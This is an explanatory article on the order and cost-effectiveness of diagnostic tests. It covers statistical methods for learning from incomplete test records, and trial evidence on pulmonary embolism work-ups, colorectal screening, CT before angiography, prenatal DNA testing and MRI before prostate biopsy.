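Suppose that in the worked example doctors do the conclusive test on 90% of patients with a positive cheap test and 10% of those with a negative one. Of 1,000 patients, 464 have the conclusive test and 86 of these are ill, a rate of 18.5% compared with the true rate of 10%. If doctors do the conclusive test on everyone with a positive result and nobody else, the rate in the complete records rises to 21%. The cheap test is positive in all of those records, so it appears useless, while the conclusive test appears well worth its cost. A program that learned only from those records would recommend the conclusive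 test for everybody straight away. That plan has a net value of 300 per patient, compared with 512.5 for starting with the cheap test.

The usual correction is to weight each tested patient by one divided by the probability that someone with the same earlier results would have had the test. In the first case, each tested patient with a positive cheap test counts as 1.11 patients and each with a negative one counts as 10. The weighted rate of illness is then 10%, the correct figure. Weighting can't help in the second case, because nobody with a negative cheap test had the later test.

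*Cost-optimal Sequential Testing via Doubly Robust Q-learning* (Zhou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) combines these weights with a second model, which predicts how much each further test would reduce the total of prediction error and testing cost. The combined estimate of a test's benefit is unbiased if at least one of the two models is correct. The method, COST-Q, starts with the last decision and works backwards, as in a decision tree. When a patient has had two tests, it also accounts for their order, because what the doctor knew when ordering the second depends on which came first.

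COST-Q assumes that doctors sometimes make each possible choice for every kind of patient, and that their choices depend only on information in the record. The second assumption is doubtful in medicine. A doctor may order a scan because a patient looks unwell and never write that down. The patients who had the scan will then be sicker than their records suggest, and the weights won't correct for the difference.

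The method's main trial included 743 men with signs of possible prostate cancer, 151 of whom had a significant cancer. Every man already had a risk score, and the program could add a blood test with a cost of 0.012 or a urine test with a cost of 0.024, both measured on the same scale as prediction error. The table gives average results for 222 men whose data were not used to train the program.

| Method | Prediction error | Cost of tests | Total |
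|---|---|---|---|
| COST-Q | 0.3925 | 0.0287 | 0.4212 |
| Both tests for everyone | 0.3924 | 0.0360 | 0.4284 |
| Learning from complete records only | 0.4323 | 0.0270 | 0.4593 |
| No further tests | 0.4704 | 0 | 0.4704 |

COST-Q predicted cancer about as well as giving everyone both tests, for 20% less, and did clearly better than learning from complete records only. But every man had actually received both tests, and the researchers created the gaps by a rule that depended only on recorded results, so the trial satisfied the doubtful assumption by design. A standard logistic regression that used all the original data, without gaps, had a lower total than COST-Q, so the correction probably did not recover everything that the gaps removed. In simulations, learning from complete records sometimes did about as well as COST-Q when both of COST-Q's models were correct.

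Missing test results also slow learning for a hospital or factory that improves its plan over time. *Online Learning of Optimal Sequential Testing Policies* (Chen and Al Kontar, 2025) describes a manufacturer that can pass a part, reject it, or pay 0.75 for a test that shows whether it is defective. A wrong decision costs 1, and either slightly under or slightly over half the parts are defective. Guessing therefore costs about 0.5 per part on average, which is less than the test. But the manufacturer needs test results to learn whether passing or rejecting is the better guess.

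Chen and Al Kontar measure how much more a method loses in total over *T* cases than someone who knew the best plan from the start. In similar problems where every decision brings feedback, the best methods keep this extra loss to roughly the square root of *T*. Chen and Al Kontar prove that when tests are skipped, it must grow at least as fast as *T*^(2/3) in the worst case. For a million cases, ignoring constants, the extra loss would be 10,000 instead of 1,000.

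A simple method achieves this rate. The tester runs every test on an initial group, uses the results to calculate the best plan by working backwards, and follows that plan for the remaining cases. For *T* cases, the initial group should contain about *T*^(2/3) times the cube root of the number of possible combinations of results. With a million cases and eight combinations, that is about 20,000 cases, or 2% of the total. This is easy to arrange for machine parts. In medicine, it means giving some patients expensive or invasive tests they don't need so that later patients can avoid them.

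## Serious hypotheses: why unlikely but dangerous explanations get early cheap tests

The ratio rule minimizes the cost of finding the cause of a problem, but it doesn't account for the harm each cause does in the meantime. A serious hypothesis is an explanation, however unlikely, that would lead to great harm if it were true and the doctor missed it. Doctors often test for such explanations before much more likely ones.

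Suppose a patient with back pain has a 60% chance of a strained muscle, a 1% chance of a spinal infection and a 39% chance of something that will resolve on its own. Missing a strain causes a loss of 50 through slower recovery, while missing an infection causes a loss of 50,000 because it can lead to paralysis. The strain and the infection each have a separate test that costs 20 and is always accurate, and treatment after a positive result prevents the whole loss.

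| | Muscle strain | Spinal infection |
|---|---|---|
| Probability | 60% | 1% |
| Uncertainty the test removes | 0.97 bits | 0.08 bits |
| Cost of the test ÷ probability | 33 | 2,000 |
| Loss if the doctor misses it | 50 | 50,000 |
| Probability × loss | 30 | 500 |

The strain test comes first by probability, entropy and the ratio rule. But if the doctor would otherwise send the patient home untreated, the infection test is worth 500 and the strain test only 30. Treating everyone for an infection would not be better than testing, assuming that weeks of strong antibiotics do more harm than good when the probability of infection is only 1%. A doctor with time for one test should therefore choose the infection test.

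When there is time for both tests, their order depends on the harm caused by delay. If results were immediate, the strain test should still go first. It would find the cause of the pain in 60% of patients and make the second test unnecessary, so testing would cost 28 on average instead of 39.80. But suppose each test takes a day, and each day without treatment causes a tenth of the full loss. Testing for a strain first then delays antibiotics by a day, an average loss of 50. Testing for an infection first delays treatment of the strain, an average loss of 3. The infection test should then go first, because the harm avoided is much larger than the 11.80 saved by starting with the strain test. In real patients that saving would be even smaller, because someone with a strained muscle can also have an infection.

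Probability multiplied by loss also sets an upper limit on what the doctor should pay for a test. If the infection test cost 600, it would not be worth doing at a probability of 1%.

### Gorry's seriousness measure

Gorry's diagnostic program used the same product to decide which of a patient's complaints to investigate first. It sorted the findings into groups, so that at least one disease could explain everything in a group. It then calculated the seriousness of each group as

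*S* = Σⱼ *P*ⱼ × *W*ⱼ

where *P*ⱼ is the probability of disease *j* given the findings in that group, and *W*ⱼ is a weight based on the cost of misdiagnosis. The program investigated the group with the highest *S*.

For example, suppose a patient has a runny nose, a sore throat and a lump in the neck. The first two findings suggest either a cold, with a probability of 95% and a weight of 1, or flu, with a probability of 5% and a weight of 20. Their seriousness is 0.95 + 1, or 1.95. The lump is either a harmless cyst (probability 97%, weight 1) or a cancer (probability 3%, weight 1,000). Its seriousness is 0.97 + 30, or about 31, so the program would set aside the other two findings and investigate the lump.

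The program recalculated *S* before choosing each test. If a scan lowered the probability of cancer to 0.05%, the seriousness of the lump would fall to 1.5, and the program would investigate the cold next.

Gorry used the measure to choose the complaint but not the test. To choose the test, he added the cost of each one to the expected loss from misdiagnosis after it, so a frightening disease did not automatically lead to an expensive test. Basing the weights on misdiagnosis also makes sense because a disease can be terrible without being worth finding early. If no treatment helps and the patient would do nothing differently, missing the disease for a month does little harm.

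Weighting a serious disease heavily can also make diagnosing it look like the safest choice, even for patients who probably don't have it, when no available test can make the disease improbable enough. A serious hypothesis therefore needs a test that can safely rule it out.

### Tests that rule out and tests that rule in

A rule-out test has high sensitivity, meaning it picks up nearly everyone who is ill, so doctors can trust a negative result. A rule-in test has high specificity, meaning it is rarely positive in healthy people, so a positive result is strong evidence of illness.

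The cheap test in the worked example is a rule-out test, with a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%. Swapping the two figures gives a rule-in test. The table shows how each would perform on 10,000 patients with back pain, 100 of whom have a spinal infection.

| | Rule-out test | Rule-in test |
|---|---|---|
| Infections missed | 5 | 40 |
| Probability of infection after a negative result | 0.08% | 0.42% |
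| False positives | 3,960 | 495 |
| Probability of infection after a positive result | 2.3% | 10.8% |

The illness is so rare that even a positive rule-in test can't confirm it, so patients who test positive need a second test whichever test goes first. Starting with the rule-out test sends 3,500 more people for that second test and finds 35 more infections, or one for every 100 extra tests. If each missed infection means a loss of 50,000, the rule-out test should go first as long as a conclusive second test costs less than 500.

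A rule-out test usually belongs early for a serious hypothesis because the hypothesis is probably false and the doctor needs a safe way to dismiss it. A rule-in test is more useful later, when the hypothesis is likely enough that a positive result would justify treatment.

### Suspected pulmonary embolism

A pulmonary embolism is a blood clot that has lodged in an artery of the lung. It can be fatal, but its most common symptoms, chest pain and breathlessness, have many other causes. Fewer than 10% of the patients whom doctors evaluate for it turn out to have it, according to Creager, Barnes and colleagues (2026), who wrote the American Heart Association's guideline on the illness. The standard work-up has three steps:

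1. **Clinical score.** The doctor asks about risk factors and examines the patient. The Wells score, for example, gives 3 points for signs of a clot in the leg and 3 if an embolism is more likely than other diagnoses. It gives 1.5 each for a fast heart rate, recent surgery or immobility, and an earlier clot, and 1 each for cancer and coughing up blood. In one version, a total above 4 makes an embolism "likely".
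2. **D-dimer.** If the probability is below 50%, the patient has a blood test for D-dimer, a fragment left over when the body breaks down a clot. A low level makes an embolism very unlikely. A high level is weak evidence for one, because many people without an embolism also have high levels, especially older people.
3. **CT scan.** Patients with a high D-dimer level, or a probability above 50%, have a scan of the lung arteries. Creager and colleagues consider a positive scan definitive.

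The scan comes last for most patients because it takes time, costs money and exposes them to radiation. *Diagnostic Management of Acute Pulmonary Embolism in COVID-19* also lists allergic reactions and kidney damage from the dye.

One popular version of the work-up, YEARS, replaces the score with three questions: whether the patient has signs of a clot in the leg, whether they have coughed up blood, and whether an embolism is the most likely diagnosis. If any answer is yes, the D-dimer level must be below the usual cut-off of 500 micrograms per litre to rule out an embolism. If all three are no, it only has to be below 1,000, because doctors can safely stop testing on weaker evidence when an embolism is less likely to begin with.

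Te Haara, De Rezende and Wang (2024), in *Diagnostic Test Accuracy of the YEARS Algorithm for Pulmonary Embolism*, combined ten studies with about 14,000 participants and found a sensitivity of 96% and a specificity of 50%. This makes YEARS a rule-out test, much like the cheap test in the worked example. If 10% of patients have an embolism, a negative result lowers the probability to 0.9%, while a positive result raises it to only 18%.

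Creager and colleagues give 2% as the accepted failure rate, the share of cleared patients who turn out to have a clot. If a patient has a 50% probability of embolism, a negative result on a test as accurate as YEARS would still leave a probability of about 7%. Because that is above 2%, the patient needs a scan even if the blood test is negative, so doing the blood test first would only waste time.

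The 4PEPS score uses this calculation in reverse. *Derivation and Validation of a 4-Level Clinical Pretest Probability Score* starts with the acceptable risk and the likelihood ratio of a negative D-dimer, and works out the highest pretest probability at which a negative result still safely rules out an embolism. With an acceptable risk of 2% and the accuracy of YEARS, that limit is about 20%.

### Missed clots and avoided scans

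Four studies tested higher D-dimer cut-offs by using them to decide who needed a scan, then following patients for three months to see whether clots appeared. *From Biomarker Measurement to Clinical Utility* reports the results of ADJUST-PE, and *Age-Adjusted and Clinical Probability Adapted D-Dimer Cutoffs to Rule Out Pulmonary Embolism* reports those of PEGeD, a Canadian study. *Integrated management of acute pulmonary embolism and the post-pulmonary embolism syndrome* reports the scans avoided in YEARS, and *Chest X-Ray Not Routinely Indicated Prior to the YEARS Algorithm* reports the failure rate. The newest study, *D-Dimer thresholds for diagnosis of pulmonary embolism based on a single question* (2025), keeps only the last of the three YEARS questions.

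| Study | D-dimer cut-off | Failure rate | Patients who could avoid a scan, compared with the older rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| ADJUST-PE | Age × 10 from age 50 | 0.3% | 29.7% instead of 6.4% (aged 75 and over) |
| YEARS | 1,000 if all three answers are no, otherwise 500 | 0.61% | 48% instead of 34% |
| PEGeD | 1,000 at low probability, 500 at intermediate | 0.05% | 66% instead of 48% |
| Single question | 1,000 if embolism is not the most likely diagnosis, otherwise adjusted for age | 0% | 68% instead of 50% |

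The failure rates aren't strictly comparable. The ADJUST-PE rate, for example, covers only patients whose D-dimer was between the old and new cut-offs, the group that the change put at risk. The comparisons with the older rule also use the same patients, rather than a separate group whom doctors managed differently.

The single-question study included 1,221 patients in 13 French emergency departments. Eighty patients had an embolism at the first visit. No patient whom doctors cleared is known to have had a clot in the next three months. Follow-up was missing for 33 people, and adjusting statistically for them raises the failure rate to 0.12%. The doctors also used the blood test for patients with a high probability of embolism, whom Creager and colleagues would send straight for a scan. The study is weak evidence for changing that advice because it included only 80 embolisms.

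A rule can also do worse on new patients. In a later check of PEGeD's cut-offs on 3,302 other patients, the rule would have cleared 1,621, of whom 38 (2.3%) had an embolism. That failure rate is above the accepted limit. Of those 38, 36 were among the 414 cleared patients whose D-dimer level was below 1,000 but above the age-adjusted cut-off, so about 9% of that group had an embolism.

Results also differ by setting. *YEARS clinical decision rule for diagnosing pulmonary embolism* reports that in Dutch general practice, where 5.5% of patients with suspected embolism had one, YEARS cleared 603 of 748 patients, and three of those cleared had an embolism. YEARS may be less safe for people who have had a clot before. *The diagnostic performance of the YEARS and Pulmonary Embolism Graduated D-dimer algorithms* found that it would have missed 2 embolisms among 83 such patients. Both were among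 the 29 who were not already taking blood thinners, but these numbers are too small for a reliable rate.

Two randomized trials compare the strategies more fairly. *Effect of a Diagnostic Strategy Using an Elevated and Age-Adjusted D-Dimer* (2021) covered 1,414 patients in 18 emergency departments in France and Spain. Each department used one strategy for a time and then switched. Combining YEARS with the age-adjusted cut-off led to fewer scans than the age-adjusted cut-off alone, and Creager and colleagues report that failure rates stayed below 2%.

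The second trial, Hydra, tested YEARS on patients with active cancer, for whom guidelines had suggested going straight to a scan. In *YEARS Algorithm for Diagnosis of Suspected Pulmonary Embolism in Patients With Cancer* (2026), Akerboom and colleagues randomly assigned 698 patients in 21 European hospitals to start with YEARS or with a CT scan. Among patients whom doctors cleared of embolism, 5 of 282 in the YEARS group had a clot or a possibly related death within 90 days, compared with 15 of 273 in the scan group. In the YEARS group, 22% of patients avoided a scan.

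The trial met its target for showing that YEARS was not meaningfully worse than scanning everyone. It doesn't prove that YEARS is safer, because the difference could be due to chance. Doctors hadn't necessarily missed the later clots, since a new clot can form after a correct negative scan.

In their 2026 guideline, Creager and colleagues support both YEARS and the age-adjusted cut-off for patients whose probability of embolism is below 50%, though they give neither the strongest grade of recommendation. They warn that these methods may miss more embolisms in places where embolism is more common.

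### The danger of testing for everything

Starting with the worst explanation can lead to far too many tests. Almost any symptom could have a fatal explanation, and a doctor who tests for every such explanation will get many false alarms. If a healthy patient has 20 independent tests for serious illnesses, each with a specificity of 95%, the chance of at least one false positive is 64%.

Freund, Rousseau and colleagues (2015), in *PERC rule to exclude the diagnosis of pulmonary embolism*, argue that emergency doctors fear missing an embolism, so they investigate too many people and expose them to unnecessary risks. Even a correct positive result can lead to harm, because better scanners find more small, isolated clots, and treating these exposes patients to drugs that can cause dangerous bleeding. Doctors call it overdiagnosis when a test finds a real abnormality that would never have hurt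 the patient.

Hydra may offer weak evidence of this. ReachMD's *YEARS Algorithm vs CTPA in Active Cancer Suspected PE* (2026) reports that 83% of the first scans were negative in both groups. That implies the first scans found roughly 59 embolisms in the scan-only group and 47 in the YEARS group, yet the scan-only group did not have fewer clots later. The extra embolisms may not have needed treatment, but a difference of about a dozen could also be due to chance.

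The best reply to the objection is that a serious hypothesis deserves a test only if its probability is above the lower testing threshold, the point below which a test is not worth its cost. That threshold has to take account of everything the first test sets in motion. Suppose the test for a spinal infection is no longer perfect but has the accuracy of the cheap test in the worked example, and every positive result leads to a conclusive test costing 500. The plan is worth doing when

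0.95 × *p* × 50,000 > 20 + 500 × (0.95 × *p* + 0.40 × (1 − *p*))

which gives a threshold of about 0.47%, or 1 patient in 215. If the doctor counted only the 20 for the first test, the threshold would appear to be 0.04%. Most of the cost of looking for a rare disease comes from following up false positives.

A 1% probability is still high enough to justify the test. But if half the infections it found would have cleared up without treatment, the benefit would halve and the threshold would rise to 0.94%, even before counting the harm from unnecessary antibiotics. Using the threshold therefore resolves the objection only if the doctor realistically estimates how much early detection helps, because using the worst possible outcome as the loss would justify testing almost everybody.

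The 2% limit serves a similar purpose for embolism. A doctor who stops testing there treats finding one clot as worth no more than 50 scans. *How to Combat Over-Testing for Patients Suspected of Pulmonary Embolism* explains that 4PEPS applies the limit from the start, so patients whose probability is 2% or lower have no further tests, not even a D-dimer. The PERC rule uses a checklist to do the same. If the doctor puts the probability below 15% and the patient meets eight criteria, such as being under 50 and having no swelling in one leg, the doctor ends the work-up at the bedside.

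### Whether doctors stop at the threshold

Many doctors seem to keep testing below the threshold, though the evidence is mostly indirect. *MOdified DIagnostic strateGy to safely ruLe-out pulmonary embolism In the emergency depArtment* reports that the share of tested patients who have an embolism has kept falling, while the failure rate in Europe and the United States has dropped below 1%. Both trends would fit with doctors testing less and less likely cases, but better tests could also explain the low failure rate.

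Scans of pregnant women are a clearer warning sign, because they also expose the fetus to radiation. Creager and colleagues cite an analysis in which only 4.1% of these scans found an embolism. That average is above 2%, so it doesn't show that doctors were wrong to scan most of these women. But some of the women must have had a much lower probability of embolism than others, and the pregnancy version of YEARS could avoid 65% of scans in the first three months.

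Doctors have also been slow to adopt the higher D-dimer cut-offs. The single-question study describes adherence in routine practice as poor, and *Retrospective Single‐Centre Evaluation of Alternative D‐Dimer Thresholds* reports that the age-adjusted cut-off is not widely used in Australia. A patient whose D-dimer falls between the old and new cut-offs then gets a scan that the trials suggest they could safely avoid.

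Fear of missing a clot is probably not the only reason. The strategy in the French and Spanish trial required doctors to assess the probability of embolism in three ways, first by judgement, then with PERC and then with YEARS. Mixing the rules incorrectly can be dangerous. According to *How to Combat Over-Testing*, using PERC with a different clinical score can push the share of missed embolisms above 5%. This is a good argument for rules as short as a single question, even if a longer rule would be slightly more accurate.

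Most of the trials measured what happens when doctors follow a rule, not whether they will follow it in ordinary practice. *Diagnostic Strategy for Suspected Pulmonary Embolism in Emergency Departments* describes a trial that comes closer to testing this. Ten emergency departments would recommend 4PEPS to their doctors, while doctors in ten others would be free to choose, with a reminder to use a validated strategy. The researchers planned to include 2,560 patients and compare the numbers of scans and serious events.

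## When to postpone the conclusive test

When doctors suspect pulmonary embolism, they leave the scan until last because a blood test makes it unnecessary for many patients. Whether that order suits another illness depends on how often the cheap test would make the conclusive one unnecessary, and on what happens to the ill patients the cheap test misses.

The simplest case is a cheap test that never makes a mistake but settles only some cases. Let *c* be its cost, *C* the cost of the conclusive test and *r* the share of cases that the cheap test settles. Starting with the conclusive test costs *C* for every patient. Starting with the cheap test costs *c* + (1 − *r*) × *C*, because the unsettled cases still need the conclusive test. The cheap test should therefore go first when

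*c* < *r* × *C*

With the worked example's costs of 20 and 500, an error-free cheap test is worth running first if it settles more than 4% of cases. The ratio rule gives the same threshold, because the conclusive test always ends the search and its ratio is therefore its cost, *C*.

A case counts towards *r* only if the doctor would cancel the conclusive test. For example, the question about cats in Taizhou would not count, because the doctors removed a lymph node anyway.

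### When the cheap test misses cases

Most cheap tests make mistakes. Suppose that a negative result ends the work-up and a positive one leads to the conclusive test. If *q* is the chance of a negative result, postponing the conclusive test saves an average of *q* × *C*. In return, every patient has the cheap test, and the ill patients who test negative lose the benefit of treatment, *b*. Postponing is worthwhile when

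*q* × *C* > *c* + *p* × (1 − *Se*) × *b*

In the worked example, 54.5% of patients test negative on the cheap test and skip the conclusive one, which saves an average of 272.5 per patient. After subtracting 20 for the cheap test and 40 for missed cases, postponing the conclusive test gains 212.5 per patient. The net value is 512.5 when testing starts with the cheap test and 300 when everyone gets the conclusive test.

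False positives make postponing the conclusive test less attractive only because they reduce *q*. A healthy patient who tests positive then has the conclusive test, which they would have had anyway, so they lose only the 20 spent on the cheap test.

The table repeats the calculation for other pre-test probabilities.

| Pre-test probability | Saved on conclusive tests | Cheap test plus missed cases | Net value, cheap test first | Net value, conclusive test for everyone |
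|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 294.5 | 28 | −73.5 | −340 |
| 5% | 286 | 40 | 146 | −100 |
| 10% | 272.5 | 60 | 512.5 | 300 |
| 20% | 245 | 100 | 1,245 | 1,100 |
| 30% | 217.5 | 140 | 977.5 | 900 |
| 50% | 162.5 | 220 | 442.5 | 500 |

Starting with the cheap test is the best plan when between about 3% and 41% of patients are ill. Below 3%, so few are ill that even this plan costs more than it gains, and the doctor should do neither test. Above 41%, fewer patients test negative and more of those who do are ill, so the doctor should not start with the cheap test, which could send ill patients home.

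At 5%, giving everyone the conclusive test would be wasteful, but giving it only to patients who test positive on a cheap test is worthwhile. Postponing an expensive test can therefore justify using it for some patients who would otherwise not be worth testing at all.

The cheap test doesn't have to be very sensitive. At a probability of 10%, it could miss up to a third of ill patients and still be worth doing first. The acceptable miss rate depends on the loss from a missed case. If treatment were worth 50,000 to an ill patient, as it was for the spinal infection, the two sides of the condition would be 272.5 and 270, so a test that misses 5% of cases would barely be good enough.

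Delay can also cancel the gain from doing the cheap test first. If each week without treatment costs an ill patient 800, and 95 in every 1,000 patients are ill and go on to treatment, waiting a week for the cheap test's result costs an average of 76 per patient. A wait of just under three weeks would erase the advantage of 212.5.

### Adding more cheap tests

Suppose several cheap tests have the same cost and accuracy, and an error on one doesn't make an error on another more likely. A patient moves on to the next test only after a positive result, and any negative result ends the work-up.

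| Cheap tests before the conclusive test | Ill patients missed per 1,000 | Conclusive tests per 1,000 | Net value per patient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 300 |
| 1 | 5 | 455 | 512.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 234 | 575.8 |
| 3 | 14 | 143 | 580.4 |
| 4 | 19 | 104 | 562.7 |

The second cheap test adds 63, the third adds less than 5, and the fourth does more harm than good. This pattern is consistent with the 41% limit. After two positive results the probability of illness is 38.5%, which is below the limit, so another cheap test is still worth doing before the conclusive test. After three it is 60%, which is above the limit, so the doctor should stop adding cheap tests.

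A single negative result should not always end the work-up. A patient with two positives followed by a negative still has a 5% probability of illness, which is above the 3% limit, so this patient should have another cheap test if there is one.

Later tests are worth much less if they tend to make the same mistakes as earlier ones. Paying for a second test that always agreed with the first would lower the net value from 512.5 to 503.4, because the second result would spare nobody the conclusive test.

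Each added test is also another chance to rule out the right diagnosis. In *COINS*, Li, Qiao and colleagues (2026) propose a way to limit the total risk in advance. Their method keeps a list of possible diagnoses and drops those that fit the patient badly. To judge one diagnosis, it pools the new patient with, for example, 199 past patients whose diagnoses are known, and excludes the 10 of the 200 whose features fit their diagnosis worst, perhaps four before a biopsy and six after it. If the new patient is among the ten, the diagnosis is dropped. A patient who has the disease is no more likely than the others to be excluded, so the total chance of dropping the true diagnosis across all stages is 10 in 200, or 5%.

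Li and colleagues apply this to skin diseases. The doctor examines the skin first and takes a biopsy only if the list of possible diagnoses is still too long. The guarantee holds only if the new patient comes from the same population as the past patients. This may not be true if the past records come from a specialist clinic and the new patient is in general practice.

### Stool tests before colonoscopy

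Böttcher and Felder apply this kind of reasoning to three tests for colorectal cancer. FIT, a stool test for blood, costs $19 and has a sensitivity of 73.3% and a specificity of 96.4%. A stool test for both blood and altered DNA costs $649 and has a sensitivity of 93.3% and a specificity of 89.8%. Colonoscopy costs about $1,445 when the risk of a fatal perforation is included.

Of 10,000 people, 2% of whom have cancer, about 500 test positive on FIT and then take the DNA test. About 173 (1.7% of the 10,000) test positive on both and go on to colonoscopy. Roughly 137 of them have cancer, so positive results on both tests raise the probability of cancer from 2% to 79%. Testing costs an average of $76 per person, about a twentieth of the cost of a colonoscopy, but the stool tests miss 63 of the 200 cancers.

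Böttcher and Felder then compare plans by the ratio of *b*, the benefit of treating an ill person, to *l*, the loss from treating a healthy one. At a 2% probability of cancer, they find:

| Benefit ÷ loss | Best plan |
|---|---|
| Up to 2.33 | Treat if FIT, the DNA test and colonoscopy are all positive |
| 2.33 to 20 | Treat if both stool tests are positive |
| Above 20 | Treat if FIT is positive |

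Colonoscopy drops out as treatment becomes more valuable because Böttcher and Felder don't treat it as conclusive. They give it a sensitivity of 88.7%, so it would wrongly clear about one in nine of the patients with cancer who reach it. When treatment is valuable enough, the harm of missing those patients outweighs the benefit of sparing a few healthy people treatment.

The table has limited use. When recalculated from the paper's accuracy and cost figures, the first switch comes near 1.5 instead of 2.33. More importantly, the paper's definition of *l* includes the price of treatment, which is $75,000, and *b* is also $75,000. The ratio therefore can't be higher than 1, so the plan with all three tests is always the best choice. Also, few surgeons would operate after a stool test alone.

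If colonoscopy were conclusive, the postponement condition would favour a shorter plan of FIT followed by colonoscopy. Doing FIT first would save $1,373 per person in colonoscopies and cost $420, nearly all of it from missed cancers. Adding the DNA test after a positive FIT would save only $47 more in colonoscopies, which is less than the $32 cost of testing plus a further $74 lost through missed cancers.

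All these figures are based on the assumption that the two stool tests make independent errors, which Böttcher and Felder acknowledge may not be true. Both tests detect blood, so bleeding from a harmless source could make both positive. In that case, more than 1.7% of people would need a colonoscopy.

### CT before coronary angiography

Calculations like these depend on assumed accuracies and losses. A randomized trial can instead compare what happens to patients under each order.

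*CT or Invasive Coronary Angiography in Stable Chest Pain* (Maurovich-Horvat, Bosserdt and colleagues, 2022) reports on DISCHARGE, a trial at 26 centres in 16 European countries. Its patients had stable chest pain and a 10% to 60% probability of obstructive coronary disease, defined as a narrowing of at least one heart artery by half or more. Their doctors had referred them for invasive angiography. The researchers randomly assigned them to start with either that procedure or a CT scan, and followed them for a median of 3.5 years.

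| | CT first | Angiography first |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 1,808 | 1,753 |
| Had invasive angiography during initial care | 22% | 97% |
| First test showed obstructive disease | 25.7% | 25.7% |
| First test was inconclusive | 5.7% | 0.3% |
| Major complications of procedures | 0.5% | 1.9% |
| Heart attack, stroke or cardiovascular death | 2.1% | 3.0% |
| Stent or bypass surgery by the end of follow-up | 14.2% | 18.0% |

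Starting with CT avoided one major complication for every 72 patients because it led to fewer angiograms. The risk per angiogram was nearly the same in both groups, with seven complications after 404 angiograms in the CT group (about 1.7%) and 30 after 1,708 in the other group (about 1.8%).

CT and angiography found obstructive disease equally often, but this doesn't prove that CT found everyone who had it. CT would give the same total if it missed some patients and wrongly identified as many others. Some of the positive scans were probably wrong, since angiography confirmed obstructive disease in only 293 of the 404 patients in the CT group who had the procedure.

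The follow-up is better evidence that any missed cases did little harm. Patients who started with CT had a lower combined risk of heart attack, stroke or death from cardiovascular disease, though the difference could be due to chance. The results are compatible with anything from a 54% lower risk to a 7% higher one. Non-fatal heart attacks alone were about equally common, at 1.3% with CT first and 1.1% with angiography first. Later stress tests were more common in the CT group, at 18.6% compared with 12.9%, so some testing was put off rather than avoided.

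The latest report on these patients, *Health Status Outcomes after Computed Tomography or Invasive Coronary Angiography* (Rieckmann, Neumann and colleagues, 2025), found no significant difference in quality of life or chest pain between the two groups after 3.5 years. According to the American College of Cardiology's summary of a 2024 analysis by age, CT reduced complications most among younger patients.

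DISCHARGE casts doubt on the 1% death rate that Böttcher and Felder cite for invasive angiography. At that rate, the roughly 2,100 angiograms in the trial would have caused about 21 deaths, but its list of major complications includes none. The case for doing CT first doesn't depend on that rate, though. CT made angiography unnecessary in 78% of patients, so if its errors did no harm, it should go first whenever it costs less than 78% as much as angiography, counting angiography's risks. At Böttcher and Felder's price of $394 for CT, that is true if angiography costs more than about $500. Maurovich-Horvat and colleagues did not compare the costs of the two strategies.

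### Fetal DNA before amniocentesis

Sometimes the conclusive test's main drawback is the harm it might do. In amniocentesis, a doctor takes fluid from the womb through a needle to examine the fetus's chromosomes. The procedure has a small risk of causing a miscarriage, so doctors can first check DNA fragments from the pregnancy in the mother's blood for signs of Down syndrome.

Suppose 1,000 women each have a 2% chance of carrying an affected fetus. If the blood test finds all 20 affected pregnancies and gives one false positive, 979 women can avoid amniocentesis. If amniocentesis causes one miscarriage in 500 procedures, doing the blood test first prevents about two miscarriages.

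Two extra miscarriages in 1,000 pregnancies matter greatly to the parents but are very hard to detect in a trial, since some pregnancies will miscarry anyway. A trial would need tens of thousands of women to measure the difference reliably. Much of the evidence on the risk therefore comes from comparing women who had amniocentesis with women who didn't, and these groups may differ in other ways.

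The blood test can't replace amniocentesis for everyone. The DNA comes from the placenta, which doesn't always match the fetus, so a positive result needs confirmation. A negative result doesn't rule out disorders that the test doesn't look for. If an ultrasound has shown a malformation that could have many genetic causes, the blood test is much less likely to identify the cause, so there is less reason to postpone amniocentesis.

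### MRI before prostate biopsy

Doctors used to offer most men with a high level of the blood marker PSA a biopsy, taking 10 to 12 samples from standard places in the prostate. An MRI scan can show whether there is anything suspicious to sample. Kasivisvanathan, Rannikko and colleagues (2018), in *MRI-Targeted or Standard Biopsy for Prostate-Cancer Diagnosis*, tested doing the MRI first in PRECISION, a trial of 500 men. Half were assigned to have the standard biopsy, and the other half to have an MRI followed by a biopsy of any suspicious areas.

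| | MRI first | Standard biopsy |
|---|---|---|
| Clinically significant cancer found | 38% | 26% |
| Clinically insignificant cancer found | 9% | 22% |
| Blood in the urine within 30 days | 30% | 63% |
| Pain at the site of the procedure | 13% | 23% |
| Serious adverse events | 2% | 2% |

The MRI was negative in 28% of the men assigned to it, and they had no biopsy. Doctors did fewer biopsies in the MRI group but found more of the dangerous cancers. The scan showed them which men could avoid a biopsy and where to put the needle in the others. In the MRI group, 44% of the samples contained cancer, compared with 18% in the standard group. Doctors must have found the extra cancers by aiming the needle better, because skipping biopsies can't reveal cancer.

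GÖTEBORG-2, a Swedish screening trial, comes closer to isolating the effect of leaving out the biopsy. In both groups, men with a high PSA level had an MRI. In the first group, they all had a standard biopsy as well, while in the second, only those with a suspicious scan had a biopsy, and only of the suspicious areas. AuntMinnie, a radiology news site, reports that 6.9% of men in the first group had a reason for a biopsy, compared with 2.8% in the second.

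*Results after Four Years of Screening for Prostate Cancer with PSA* (2024) reports outcomes for about 6,600 men in each group. Leaving out the standard biopsy cut diagnoses of insignificant cancer by 57% and of significant cancer by 16%, though the second difference could be due to chance. If the strategy were missing dangerous cancers, more of them should eventually turn up at an advanced stage. After a median of 3.9 years, doctors had found 15 advanced or high-risk cancers in the MRI group and 23 in the other group. These numbers are reassuring but small, and four years may be too short to judge the strategy because prostate cancer often grows slowly.

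The postponement condition counts every missed case as a loss, so it leaves out the benefit of finding fewer insignificant cancers. Kasivisvanathan and colleagues cite randomized trials in which men with such cancers did not benefit from treatment, but some men still have surgery or radiotherapy and suffer the side effects. Good's theorem implies that finding a harmless cancer should do no harm, since the doctor can leave it alone, but the theorem doesn't apply when patients and doctors find that hard to do.

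To learn how often a negative MRI misses cancer, doctors must biopsy men whose MRI was negative. Aloufi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Long‐Term Observed Risk of Clinically Significant Prostate Cancer After Negative mpMRI*, report significant cancer in 8 of 138 such men (about 6%) in a British trial. *Reliability of Negative Prostate MRI for Biopsy Decision‐Making*, a study of Chinese men at a single hospital, found it in 8% of 125. The true rates may be higher, because biopsies also miss cancers.

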